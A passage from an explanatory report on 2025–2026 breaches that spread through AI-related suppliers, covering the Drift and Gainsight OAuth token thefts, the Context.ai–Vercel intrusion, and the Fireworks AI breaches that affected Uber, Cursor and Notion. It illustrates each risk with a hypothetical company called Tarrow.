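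How much data each company lost depended heavily on what it kept in Salesforce. Proofpoint's case records contained little besides names and email addresses. Dynatrace, which makes software-monitoring tools, did not use Salesforce for support cases, so the thief got only business contacts. Cloudflare managed its support work in Salesforce and lost the text of its customers' conversations.

At least one attempt failed. The thief tried a stolen token on Okta, but its Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses.

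### The estimate of 700 and the AI companies

The usual victim count comes from Austin Larsen of Google, who told Cybersecurity Dive in late August that his team knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". News reports have sometimes dropped "potentially". In early September, a Google Cloud spokesperson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution about "hundreds of victims where data was stolen", but Google did not give an exact count.

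Salesforce had said that the activity may have given access to a "small number" of customers' accounts. This could fit Google's estimate if Salesforce meant a small share of its customers, but it would have given readers a poor idea of the scale. Google found on 28 August that the thefts extended beyond Salesforce but kept its estimate at 700, so the figure may leave out some companies that the thief reached only through another connection.

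The victim-tracking website *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise* lists about 30 companies, less than 5% of Google's estimate of the total number of victims. Most sell software to other businesses. Such companies often have a chat agent for prospective buyers and a support desk with many technical cases, so they may be overrepresented among the victims. They may also be more willing than a manufacturer or a bank to publish a technical account of a breach.

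No developer of a major AI model is on the list. Krebs on Security named OpenAI among the services whose tokens the thief had stolen, but such a token would belong to a Drift customer that had connected an OpenAI account, so its theft would not show that anyone had entered OpenAI's own systems. Salesloft is the clearest case of an AI company involved in the incident, since its Drift product was an AI chat agent.

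If OpenAI's engineers had asked Cloudflare, one of OpenAI's suppliers, for help, their messages could have been among the stolen support cases. Cloudflare has not named the customers whose cases the thief took, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI was one of them.

The Workspace mailboxes belonged to Google's customers, and Google says it never used Drift. Some reports wrongly included Google among the victims. CRN, for instance, cited the mailboxes as evidence that the thief had breached Google itself. Google did lose data from a Salesforce account in 2025, but in a separate series of attacks.

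### Who was responsible

Google calls the thief UNC6395, a label for a group it has not identified, and Cloudflare calls it GRUB1. Neither name refers to a known organisation.

On 28 August, a Telegram channel opened whose name combined those of three well-known hacking groups, Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters. Its participants repeatedly claimed responsibility for the Drift thefts but offered no proof. Larsen told Krebs on Security that there was no compelling evidence linking ShinyHunters or any other known group to the thefts, and that the channel's most active members seemed to know only what they had read in public reports.

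In September, ShinyHunters claimed to have taken 1.5 billion Salesforce records from 760 companies (Dissent, 2025, *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks*). To support its claim, the group gave the news site BleepingComputer a file listing source code folders from Salesloft's GitHub account, according to ITPro's *The Salesloft hackers claim they have 1.5 billion compromised Salesforce records*. The group said it had found the Drift tokens by scanning the stolen code with a tool that searches for secrets.

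By then Salesloft had announced that the attack began in GitHub, so anyone could have repeated that part of the story. A list of folders that matched Salesloft's own would have been harder for an outsider to invent. If the list is genuine, it suggests that the group was involved or had contact with someone who was, though criminals also trade and share stolen files. ShinyHunters said it found the customers' tokens by scanning the code, but Mandiant found that the thief took them from Drift's cloud environment. The group may have left out a step.

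Separate attacks in 2025 add to the confusion. Callers persuaded employees to connect a malicious application to their company's Salesforce account, and Google says the extortionists consistently called themselves ShinyHunters. The victims included Adidas, Qantas and Google. Both these attacks and the Drift theft took Salesforce data through OAuth, but the callers needed an employee at each company to approve their application, while the Drift thief used access that the companies had already given to a legitimate one.

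The voice-phishing group opened a website in October to extort its victims, according to Krebs on Security's *Tag Archives* (2025), and also claimed responsibility for the Discord breach. The group has claimed many well-known attacks, so each claim warrants caution.

Google has given inconsistent accounts of the motive. CyberScoop reported in August that Google considered the Drift thief financially motivated. About a week later, Google's spokesperson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the company could not say whether the aim was money or espionage, or which country the thief came from.

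### The Gainsight thefts

Three months after the Drift exports, the same pattern appeared at another supplier, Gainsight. Many companies had connected its software for managing customer relationships to Salesforce. On 19 November 2025, Salesforce noticed requests that used Gainsight's OAuth tokens but did not come from Gainsight's systems. It revoked all of Gainsight's tokens and warned customers that someone might have accessed their data.

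Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) noted that Gainsight had earlier confirmed it was a victim of the Drift thefts. TechNadu's *Salesforce Data Stolen via Third-Party Gainsight, ShinyHunters Claim Breach* reported that ShinyHunters then told BleepingComputer they had used secrets from those thefts to access another 285 Salesforce accounts through Gainsight. If the claim is true, this was the Tarrow example on a large scale. A secret in Gainsight's stolen records would have given the thieves access to Gainsight's own store of tokens, and through those tokens to its customers' Salesforce accounts.

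Gainsight's technology chief, Prem Parameswaran, later published evidence that makes this less likely. In *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, he writes that someone claiming to be the attacker emailed Mandiant a file of 285 tokens on 20 November. Mandiant found that the tokens dated from October 2017 to August 2023. By late November 2025, only about 23 percent of them were still in Gainsight's systems. All 285 could have been there together only around August 2023, two years before the Drift thefts.

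If the thieves had used a password from the Drift data to enter Gainsight's live systems in autumn 2025, they should also have found tokens from 2024 and 2025. Their behaviour also suggests that they were working from an old list. On 22 October they checked about 250 tokens in bulk, apparently to learn which still worked, but they did not start using them to read customers' data until 16 November.

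A connection is still possible, because a secret from the Drift thefts could have led an attacker to an old copy of the tokens on a forgotten machine. Gainsight found no such copy in its current systems or backups, but it acknowledges that the tokens may have leaked from somewhere outside its control. Its logs cover only the past year, so Mandiant could not investigate what happened in 2023. Gainsight's *Mandiant Investigation Summary* says that Mandiant found no evidence of an active intruder in those logs, but that does not establish that nobody ever broke in.

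The number 285 appears in both accounts, so the people who spoke to BleepingComputer probably had the file of tokens or knew someone who did. The match is much weaker evidence about where the tokens came from. The number of victims may also be lower than 285, since some of the tokens may no longer have worked.

Customers were exposed whichever account is right. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, warned its member firms that thieves could have accessed the firms' data if a firm or one of its vendors had an active Gainsight connection to Salesforce. It compared the incident to the Drift thefts and said criminals could use the data to target the firms' customers.

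Gainsight blames the incident mainly on tokens that lasted too long. If a customer approved the connection in 2017 and forgot about it, the token might still give access to the customer's Salesforce account eight years later. Gainsight now replaces its access tokens every few hours and allows each refresh token to work only once.

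## AI tools that employees connect to company accounts

Companies chose to install Drift and connect it to Salesforce, but an employee can connect an AI tool to a work account without anyone else at the company knowing.

### One consent screen

Suppose a marketing manager at Tarrow needs a sales presentation by the next morning. She finds an AI assistant that builds slides and clicks "Sign in with Google" because it's quicker than creating another password. Google shows her a screen that names the assistant and lists the permissions it requests, such as reading her email and opening her files in Google Drive. She clicks "Allow", and the assistant starts on her slides.

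She has created an OAuth grant, as Tarrow's administrator did for the CRM connector, and Tarrow now has a supplier that its security team has never assessed. This time nobody signed a contract or asked how the supplier stores its tokens, and the finance department won't see an invoice because the tool is free. The grant may also cover files that colleagues have shared with her.

Some applications only confirm the employee's identity. They receive little more than her name and email address, so an attacker who breaks into one gains little access to Tarrow. An application that requests access to her mail and files shows the same kind of permission screen with the same button.

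### From Context.ai to Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and apps for other companies. On 19 April 2026, it disclosed that an intruder had entered its internal systems through an AI tool that one of its employees used.

The tool came from Context.ai, a start-up. According to its *Security Update* (2026), the company released its AI Office Suite in June 2025 for individual users, who could sign up on their own. The suite's AI agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could act in a user's other applications. For actions in other applications, Context.ai used another company's service, which it did not name.

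The first two steps below come from Context.ai's statement and the rest from Vercel (2026):

1. In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its part of Amazon's cloud. The intruder had probably taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of the suite's users.
2. One token belonged to a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The intruder appears to have used it to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.
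3. The intruder took over the employee's Google account, and through it the employee's account on Vercel.
4. From there the intruder moved into one of Vercel's internal environments and on through other systems.
5. The intruder listed and decrypted customers' environment variables that were not marked "sensitive".

Neither company has fully explained the third step. A token's scopes normally allow less than full control of an account. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggests several ways the intruder could have got from the Google account into Vercel's systems, including passwords found in email or files. Permission to read someone's email can be nearly as useful to an intruder as a password, because many services send login links and password resets by email.

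Context.ai hired the security firm CrowdStrike in March, warned one customer, and shut down the suite and its servers. It did not learn until April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens. Shutting down a product doesn't necessarily cancel its tokens, because Google decides whether to accept them. Neither Context.ai nor Vercel has said whether the intruder first used the Vercel employee's token before or after the shutdown.

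Context.ai wrote that "Vercel is not a Context customer," which is consistent with Vercel's description of Context.ai as a tool that an employee used. Vercel had not bought Context.ai's business product, which customers run on their own systems, but the employee had signed up for the separate consumer product. Context.ai therefore held a credential to a Vercel account without any agreement between the companies. A review based on Vercel's contracts would have missed Context.ai, much as a review of 3CX's suppliers would have missed X_TRADER.

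Vercel and Context.ai each put some of the blame on the other, CyberScoop reported in *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*. Context.ai wrote that Vercel's own settings appeared to have let an employee grant such broad permissions. Vercel did not address this in its bulletin. Both criticisms seem fair. Context.ai lost the tokens and took weeks to realise it, but a stricter setting at Vercel could have stopped the employee from granting that access.

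According to The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026), the security firm OX Security gave a different starting point, saying the employee had installed Context.ai's browser extension, which Google had removed from its store on 27 March. The extension had its own grant to read Google Drive files. But that grant's identifier differs from that of the application Vercel told administrators to look for, so the Office Suite is the better-supported route.

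### When it began and who did it

On 20 April, Trend Micro dated the start of the attack to about June 2024, which would have given the intruder 22 months. It marked the date as confirmed by a statement from Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch. The next day, Trend Micro moved the start to February 2026 and acknowledged that it had also overstated how many customers' secrets were exposed. The 2024 date was hard to believe because Context.ai did not release the suite until a year after it.

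Hudson Rock collects data that criminals have stolen with malware. According to its report *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai*, this data includes records from a Context.ai employee's computer that was infected in February 2026 with Lumma Stealer, a program that copies saved passwords and login sessions. The employee had been searching for cheats for the game Roblox.

Hudson Rock calls this infection the "likely" origin of the break-in, mostly because of its timing. It came a month before the break-in, and Hudson Rock has no other such infection on record for Context.ai. The stolen logins Hudson Rock names were for Google Workspace and several developer services, but not for Amazon's cloud, where Context.ai found the intruder. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed by Context.ai, but Context.ai's statement doesn't mention malware.

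Hudson Rock also says that quick action on its data could have prevented the attack. It sells warnings about this kind of infection, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its records show that the infected employee belonged to a Vercel team called "context-inc", so Context.ai seems to have been a customer of Vercel, even though Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai.

Someone using the ShinyHunters name claimed responsibility and offered the stolen data for $2 million. Austin Larsen of Google, who had also doubted that group's link to the Drift thefts, thought the seller was probably an impostor. Rauch said he strongly suspected that AI had made the attackers faster, citing their speed and their knowledge of Vercel. Neither is firm evidence of AI use, and Trend Micro notes that ordinary scripts could explain some of the speed.

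### The "sensitive" setting

Suppose a company called Tarrow runs its refund assistant on Vercel, and in 2025 an engineer saved the company's OpenAI key there as an environment variable. He could have marked the value as sensitive, but the assistant worked just as well without that setting, so he left it off.

Vercel encrypted the key whether or not it was marked sensitive, but the setting determined when its systems would decrypt it. According to Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, published when the company introduced the setting, sensitive values could be decrypted only during builds, when Vercel prepares a new version of an app. Tarrow's engineers could read any other variable in Vercel's dashboard, which is useful for checking which key a project uses. This also helped the intruder, who had reached systems that could decrypt those values.

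Reports disagree about whether ordinary variables were encrypted in storage. Trend Micro wrote that they were not and attributed this to Rauch, but the training organisation SANS quotes Rauch as saying that all customers' variables were "fully encrypted at rest". The dispute matters little to Tarrow, because encryption in storage doesn't stop an intruder who can get the system to decrypt the value. Vercel said it had no evidence that the intruder read any sensitive values.

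Whether Tarrow lost its key therefore depended on a setting its engineer had little reason to think about. Trend Micro argues that few people will use a protection they have to switch on separately for every secret. It gives no figures, but the engineer's case makes the claim plausible, since switching the protection on offered him no immediate benefit. Trend Micro also estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects could have up to 1,500. Some of those would be harmless settings such as public web addresses.

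Deleting the project would not make Tarrow safe, as Vercel warned its customers. Tarrow has to cancel the old key at OpenAI.

A key stolen from Vercel may have been in use before the company disclosed its breach. Andrey Zagoruiko, a Vercel customer, reported that OpenAI warned him about a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement. He said the key had existed only on Vercel. Trend Micro cautions that this is a single public report and doesn't prove that Vercel knew of the breach by then.

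The key could also have leaked some other way. Vercel's wider search found a few more victims of the April attack, and a separate group of customer accounts that seemed to have been compromised without going through Vercel's systems. TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise' exposed* quotes Rauch as saying that the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai, and that malware was being spread to find keys to Vercel and other services. Vercel has not said how many customers were in either group. It closed the incident on 16 October.

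### What Vercel changed

On 20 April, Vercel announced that it would make new environment variables sensitive by default. According to the release notes for its command-line tool, the default applied to live and preview versions of an app, and developers could opt out. Customers still had to review their existing variables. In July, Vercel also began hiding sensitive values of 32 characters or more in its build logs (Healey, 2026, *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values*).

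Vercel later replaced the on-off setting with a choice between two types, described in Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*:

| | Config | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Settings that people may need to check | Passwords, API keys and tokens |
| Team members can read it after saving | Yes, if they have access | No, they can only replace it |
| The running app can use it | Yes | Yes |

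Choosing between Config and Secret makes developers think about what each value is. But Vercel also ended a team policy that had forced every live or preview variable to be sensitive. Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* notes that the policy had also applied to harmless settings. The policy was a crude but effective safeguard, and without it, a key that an engineer mislabels as Config stays readable.

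Variables that an integration creates take more work to turn into Secrets. Customers must disconnect the integration, replace its keys and reconnect it with an advanced option switched on, and many will probably put that off.

In November, Zorz (2026) reported in *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* that Vercel was starting to tie each login session to one device. This should make a session that malware has copied useless on another computer, but it would not cancel a token that an outside tool holds for an employee's Google account.

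### Vimeo's connection to Anodot

Attackers took data from the video site Vimeo in the same month through Anodot, which supplies AI-driven business analytics. RH-ISAC, a group through which retailers and hotels share warnings, describes in *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers* how thieves used tokens stolen from a supplier to take data from several companies, mostly from their Snowflake accounts.

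Vimeo said the databases held mainly technical data and video titles, along with some customers' email addresses (The Record, *Video site Vimeo blames security incident on Anodot breach*). ShinyHunters later published hundreds of gigabytes of the data, and Have I Been Pwned counted 119,000 email addresses in it (*Vimeo Data Breach*).

The thieves got into Vimeo through a supplier's access, as at Vercel, though the claim that they used tokens taken from Anodot rests largely on ShinyHunters' own account. But Vimeo called Anodot a vendor it used, and nothing in the reports suggests that a single employee had approved the connection. Vimeo could have assessed Anodot beforehand, and it knew which credentials to disable once it heard of the breach, which makes the case closer to Drift than to Context.ai.

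### Whether to approve every connection

Google lets administrators block outside applications or limit what they can access. Trend Micro recommends treating every application with an OAuth grant as a supplier, by reviewing it before use, renewing its permission periodically and watching for unusual activity. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security argued that the AI companies behind these tools hold many customers' tokens with broad permissions and are often too young to have mature security. Both firms sell security products, but the Vercel case supports their concerns. Vercel said the compromise at Context.ai could have affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

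A review of Context.ai in 2025 would have had a good chance of flagging the tool's broad permissions, though it might not have predicted the break-in. A reviewer can ask why a tool for making slides needs access to everything, while an employee with a deadline probably won't ask.

Reviews cost time, though. If approval takes two weeks and Tarrow's marketing manager needs her slides tomorrow, she can download the sales figures and upload them to an assistant through a personal account. That changes what Tarrow stands to lose:

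| | Work account connected to the assistant | Files uploaded to a personal account |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief at the supplier can get | Current mail and files, within the permissions granted | The files she uploaded and her conversations |
| Whether Tarrow can see the connection | Yes, in Google's administrator settings | Usually not |
| Whether Tarrow can end it | Yes, by revoking the grant | Only if she deletes the files or the supplier does |

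An attack like the one on Vercel would have been much harder if the employee had used a personal account, because the supplier would have held no token for the company's systems. But a personal account may be worse for keeping a particular document secret. Tarrow would not know that the supplier had the file, and the copy could stay there after the employee left.

Reviewing every connection equally strictly would therefore push some employees towards a risk the company can't see. A better rule is to sort requests by the access they would grant. Tarrow could let anyone use a work account just to sign in, or to share individual files they pick, and require approval for tools that want a whole mailbox or Drive. It would then have few enough approval requests to answer each within a day or so. Offering an approved assistant that does most of what people want would also help, because the marketing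 manager was looking for slides and had no attachment to the tool she found.

Approvals should also expire. Context.ai closed its Office Suite in March 2026, after which customers had no reason to keep it connected. An administrator who hadn't heard about the closure would have left the app's access in place, but automatic expiry after a month without normal use would have ended it.

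## Inference providers and the 2026 Fireworks AI breach

Tarrow's refund assistant runs its model through an inference provider. Customers often give such providers training data and keys as well as questions. In October 2026, attackers broke into Fireworks AI, a provider with more than 10,000 customers, twice. Uber, the coding tool Cursor and the workspace app Notion each traced a data loss to Fireworks.

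### What an inference provider holds besides the model

Suppose Tarrow wants to move its assistant to a cheaper open model, one that anyone can download and run. It rents the model from an inference provider and sets it up in four steps:

1. Tarrow uploads 20,000 old support chats so that the provider can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a customer's own examples. The provider now holds the chats and the new model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
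2. An engineer creates an evaluation job, in which the model answers test questions and a program scores the answers. The program asks an OpenAI model to do the scoring, so the engineer stores Tarrow's OpenAI key with the provider as an environment variable.
3. New chats arrive every week. To avoid uploading them by hand, Tarrow gives the provider a key to a folder in Tarrow's own cloud storage.
4. The assistant goes live, and the provider starts handling customers' questions and the model's answers.

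A zero data retention agreement on live requests covers only the fourth step. The provider must keep the chats until it finishes training on them, and the keys for as long as the jobs need them. Tarrow's provider now holds two keys to Tarrow's other systems, much as a gateway does, while a provider that only answers requests needs no such access.

The storage key is the easiest to overlook. Tarrow's weekly chats never left the company's own storage, but anyone who stole the provider's key could read them there.

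### Two break-ins in October

Fireworks started in 2022 and is based in San Mateo, California (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). It runs open models for other companies and was valued at $17.5 billion in July 2026.

On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It published its first bulletin three days later. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares that bulletin with a later one. In the first, Fireworks reported that the intruder had reached the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customers' accounts. The variables included API keys and tokens like the OpenAI key in Tarrow's second step.

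The second break-in came through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. That company had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day the intruder used it to reach Fireworks' machines and run a program there, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected this the same day and has seen no successful entry into its customer-facing systems since 25 October, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese report on the company's statements.

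Fireworks hired Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' investigations team, and published a much longer list of affected data on 9 November:

| Data | First bulletin, 9 October | Update, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Keys that customers had stored | Accessed in a limited number of accounts | Accessed in a limited number of accounts |
| Customers' datasets | No evidence of access | Accessed in a limited number of accounts |
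| Customers' models | No evidence of access | Incomplete weights accessed in a limited number of accounts |
| Account and billing records | No evidence of access | Accessed, including addresses, invoices and balances |
| Live prompts and outputs | No evidence of access | No evidence of access |

Part of the growth came from the second break-in, which had not happened when Fireworks wrote the first bulletin. But the first bulletin also didn't give customers a good idea of what they might already have lost. On the day it published the bulletin, Fireworks told Uber that someone had used the stolen credentials on resources tied to Uber's account. The exposed files were in Uber's own storage, so this doesn't contradict the "no evidence" statement about datasets.

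Fireworks reported no impact on its Inference, Training SDK and Nexus products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). By default, these products keep no customer data after use, so an intruder would have found little stored there. Fireworks also temporarily disabled self-service dataset uploads and downloads for training and for batch inference, in which a customer submits a large file of questions at once.

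### Uber: licence records read with a valid credential

Uber had put images of driving licences in a cloud storage area it set up for Fireworks to work in. On 7 October, someone used credentials stolen from Fireworks to read the images. Fireworks had discovered the misuse of its credentials on 6 October but did not tell Uber until 9 October. Uber then cut the connection, and on 13 October it confirmed that the intruder had seen personal data.

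A warning on 6 October might have let Uber close the storage in time. Fireworks may not have known by then which customers' resources the credentials could open, but a provider with a current list of the customer keys it holds could have warned every customer whose key was listed.

Uber's own security team monitored the storage, but Uber told the Iowa authorities in a letter that no alarm had gone off, because the intruder used valid credentials and routes already approved for Fireworks (Lazzaroni, 2026, *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées*). In 2025, Rapid7 had warned Salesforce customers about much the same problem with stolen tokens.

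The stolen credentials did not give access to any of Uber's other systems, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026).

The files included names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers, though perhaps not all of these for every person. The data was about people who had worked through Uber's platforms in the United States, and nothing published so far suggests that passengers were affected. Stan (2026), in *Uber drivers’ licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack*, found it unclear why an inference provider had licence data. The storage held licence images and text extracted from them, so Uber may have been using a model to read licences, but Uber has not explained why Fireworks had the data.

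News reports gave two very different totals for the people affected. Stan reported 7,870 on 15 November, while other outlets gave 149,346. The state filings account for both:

| Filing | People |
|---|---|
| South Carolina | 3,430 |
| Massachusetts | 2,567 |
| Rhode Island | 1,873 |
| **These three states, the early count** | **7,870** |
| Texas | 4,296 |
| Iowa | 2,999 |
| Vermont | 1,071 |
| **All six states** | **16,236** |
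| **National total, given in the Texas filing of 13 November** | **149,346** |

The early count was the sum of the state figures that reporters had found by then. The Texas filing also included a national total of 149,346, which is the better number. About 133,000 of those people live outside the six states. Many are probably in California and Illinois, where Uber also notified residents but reporters had initially found no count.

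As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had seen no reports of anyone misusing the licences, but Uber had begun notifying people only three days earlier, so the absence of reports means little.

### Cursor: from a storage key to an altered extension

Cursor's AI agents read and edit a developer's files and run commands. For each session, Cursor can keep a trace, a record of what the agent was asked to do and what it did. Cursor shared some of these traces with Fireworks through storage that Fireworks could read but not change.

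Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, describes what followed:

1. An attacker obtained the key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied data from the shared storage. Cursor says Fireworks had exposed the key.
2. The traces were mostly from 2025, from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode and whose sessions Cursor was allowed to use for training. A small number contained credentials that nobody had removed.
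3. Starting with those credentials, the attacker got into some of the online services that Cursor used. These held old source code, support emails, summaries of some agent conversations and further credentials, including some that users had sent to Cursor's support team.
4. On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the servers behind Cursor's extension marketplace.

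The first key allowed only reading, and that limit worked as intended. But some of the text it gave access to contained credentials with wider permissions, and the attacker ended up distributing code to developers' computers. Similarly, Pellow's Drift token gave access to a support case that contained a key to Tarrow's storage.

Credentials end up in agent traces even more easily than in support cases. Suppose a Tarrow engineer asks a coding agent why the refund assistant can't reach the CRM. The agent prints the program's settings, including the CRM token, then finds a misspelled address and corrects it. The engineer never typed or pasted the token and may not have noticed it, but it is now in the trace.

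Removing credentials afterwards is difficult. A scanning program can find an Amazon key by its format, but a password can look like any other word. An agent that never sees a credential can't record it, but many tasks people give coding agents require one.

Fewer than 0.01 percent of Cursor's customers had API credentials exposed in the traces. A typical customer was therefore unlikely to be affected, but even one working credential can be enough for a serious breach. Cursor has not said whose credentials gave access to its own services. Its engineers presumably use Cursor, so some of the traces may have come from their sessions.

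The altered extension was available for about 11 hours, from 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. According to Cursor's first notice, published that day, the extension tried to set up a backdoor that would let the attacker log in to the developer's computer. This failed on most machines because the malicious code contained errors and lacked administrator rights. The code still sent the attacker details of the computer and left files that remained after the developer removed the extension.

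Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users may have received the extension, based on who requested the affected versions that day. The number who installed a working backdoor is probably far lower. Cursor first named one altered version and had no evidence of others, but it later added a second.

Anthropic had not published the altered copies, but they carried the genuine extension's identifier, so developers had little chance of spotting the problem. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that copies from other official sources were safe, and cites a Microsoft statement that the malicious versions never appeared on Microsoft's own marketplace.

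Cursor moved all its model requests away from Fireworks. It last saw the attacker on 1 November, when it blocked an attempt. Cursor accepted some responsibility, saying the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate."

### Notion: chat transcripts from a side job

Notion lets people write and organise documents, and has an AI assistant that answers questions about them. Notion used Fireworks to run some of the assistant's models and to sort past chats into categories for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use the AI.

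Notion's understanding of its losses changed within a week, as it sets out in Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers accessed a small set of data. Notion finds only artificial test data in it. |
| 3 November | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks. |
| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks. |
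| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers may have accessed customer data. |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms the final set of affected data, which includes chat transcripts. |
| 9 November | Notion contacts the affected customers. |

Notion disconnected from Fireworks the morning after the first warning, when it still believed no customer data was involved. But deleting its files could not recover copies the attackers already had, and Notion had to wait for Fireworks to tell it what those copies contained.

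The exposed transcripts came from fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces, and all of them had been used for Insights. The gap in Tarrow's first step is that a provider can discard each live prompt immediately after answering it and still expose the same conversation, because the customer sent a second copy for analysis. A company that asks its provider only about how it retains live prompts would miss that copy.

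For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts had no labels showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. That makes them less useful to a thief, but people often identify themselves in what they type, for example when they ask for help shortening a letter to a named landlord about unpaid rent. Notion advised affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat.

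The Notion transcripts also left out the results of tool calls, which are the material the assistant fetches from documents and other systems while it works. This probably kept many private documents, and perhaps some keys, from the attackers. In Cursor's case, the attacker got credentials from a record of the agent's work in the traces.

Notion wrote that it would raise its standards for protecting data "even though this was not a breach of our systems." Its description of the breach is accurate, as was OpenAI's when it wrote the same about the Mixpanel theft, but Notion had chosen to send the transcripts to Fireworks.

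### LLMjacking, the reported motive

Fireworks attributed the attacks to a financially motivated group that practises LLMjacking, which means stealing access to paid AI models for use or resale.

A thief who found Tarrow's OpenAI key in an evaluation job could connect it to a website that sells cheap access to AI models. The site would use the key to send its customers' questions to OpenAI, which would charge Tarrow for the answers. The requests would at first look to OpenAI like ordinary use by a paying account.

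Charges can exceed $100,000 in a single day, according to a report that Google's threat researchers and Mandiant published on 2 November 2026. Greig reports that the total reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Tarrow could lose more over a weekend than it pays for AI in a year.

These amounts were among the largest in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2026, and a company that loses $500 to a stolen key is unlikely to hire Mandiant, so they are a poor guide to the typical loss. The figures also cover several cloud and model providers and are not an estimate of what Fireworks' customers lost.

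The motive fits the theft of API keys from evaluation jobs well. It may also fit the altered Claude Code extension, because developers' computers often hold keys for AI models and a backdoor would have helped the attacker collect more of them. It doesn't explain the theft of driving licences, which are no use for running a model. The intruder may have taken them simply because the credentials gave access to the storage and criminals can sell identity documents too.

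The attribution comes from Fireworks itself, and Bot Mutiny could not check it. It still deserves some weight because investigators at Unit 42 have seen evidence that outsiders have not.

### One intrusion or several

Uber, Cursor and Notion all traced their losses to Fireworks, but David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

The intruder read Uber's files on 7 October, more than two weeks before the second break-in, so that theft must have happened during the first. Cursor has not said when the attacker obtained its key. The altered extension appeared five days after the second break-in, but the key could have been stolen in either one. Fireworks first contacted Notion nine days after the second break-in, so the transcripts more likely came from that one, though they could have come from the first.

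Even if every credential came from the same break-in, different people may have used them. Google's researchers found that some groups specialise in breaking into companies and then hand the access to others who resell it. One buyer could have taken Uber's key and another Cursor's. But Fireworks referred to "the unauthorized third party" when describing the events of 24 October, which suggests it blames the same intruder for both break-ins. No group had claimed the thefts by mid-November.

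As of 15 November, Fireworks had not disclosed how the intruder first got its internal credentials. Rojas's account five days later traces the Cursor attack back only to the key exposed at Fireworks. Fireworks has replaced the affected credentials and removed access rights that accounts didn't need. Until it explains how the first credentials were stolen, customers deciding whether to reconnect can't judge whether the same method would work again.

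## Apps and gateways that sit between users and model providers

Fireworks runs AI models for its customers, while many other companies mainly pass messages to the firms that run the models. These intermediaries can still hold conversations, keys or both. In October 2026, an intruder got into a system belonging to one of them, OpenCode Console, which stored customers' keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The same month, researchers reported that another, 302.ai, had left 17.6 million files open to anyone on the internet.

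### Wrapper apps, aggregators and gateways

A wrapper app passes its users' messages to another company's model. Chat & Ask AI, for instance, lets people choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The app's developer pays those companies, and the user has an account only with the developer.

An aggregator sells access to many companies' models through one account. 302.ai, for example, offers businesses ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini.

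A gateway, like the one Tarrow uses, holds the keys to a team's existing accounts with model providers. The team's engineers and programs never handle the keys.

| | Wrapper app | Aggregator | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual customer | A member of the public | A developer or business | A team with its own accounts at model providers |
| Whose key reaches the model provider | The app developer's | The aggregator's | The team's |
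| What it usually stores | Users' full chat histories | Account balances, and often prompts, answers and files | The team's keys, and sometimes logs of requests |
| Who can read the messages, besides the model provider | The developer's staff | The aggregator's staff | The operator's staff, and the team's administrators if there are logs |
| Main prize for a thief | Private conversations | Conversations and paid credit | Keys that work directly at the model providers |

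Some companies fit more than one column, since a gateway can also sell credit and an aggregator can accept a customer's own keys. All three normally need the readable text of a message to forward it. Encrypting the connection protects a message on its way to the intermediary and then to the model provider, but not while the intermediary handles it.

### Whose privacy promises apply

Suppose a man uses a wrapper app to ask Claude whether he should declare bankruptcy.

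1. The app sends his question to the developer's server, which saves it under his account.
2. The server forwards the question to Anthropic with the developer's API key. Anthropic sees a request from the developer and may have no idea who the man is.
3. The answer comes back the same way. The developer saves it too, so that he can reread the conversation tomorrow.
4. Anthropic deletes its copy after the period set in its agreement with the developer. The other copy stays on the developer's server until the developer removes it.

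Anthropic made its storage promises to the app's developer, and they cover only Anthropic's copy of the conversation. If the app's user asks Anthropic to delete his conversation, Anthropic may be unable to tell which requests were his. The contract terms on subprocessors don't help him either, because they cover Anthropic's suppliers and the developer is its customer.

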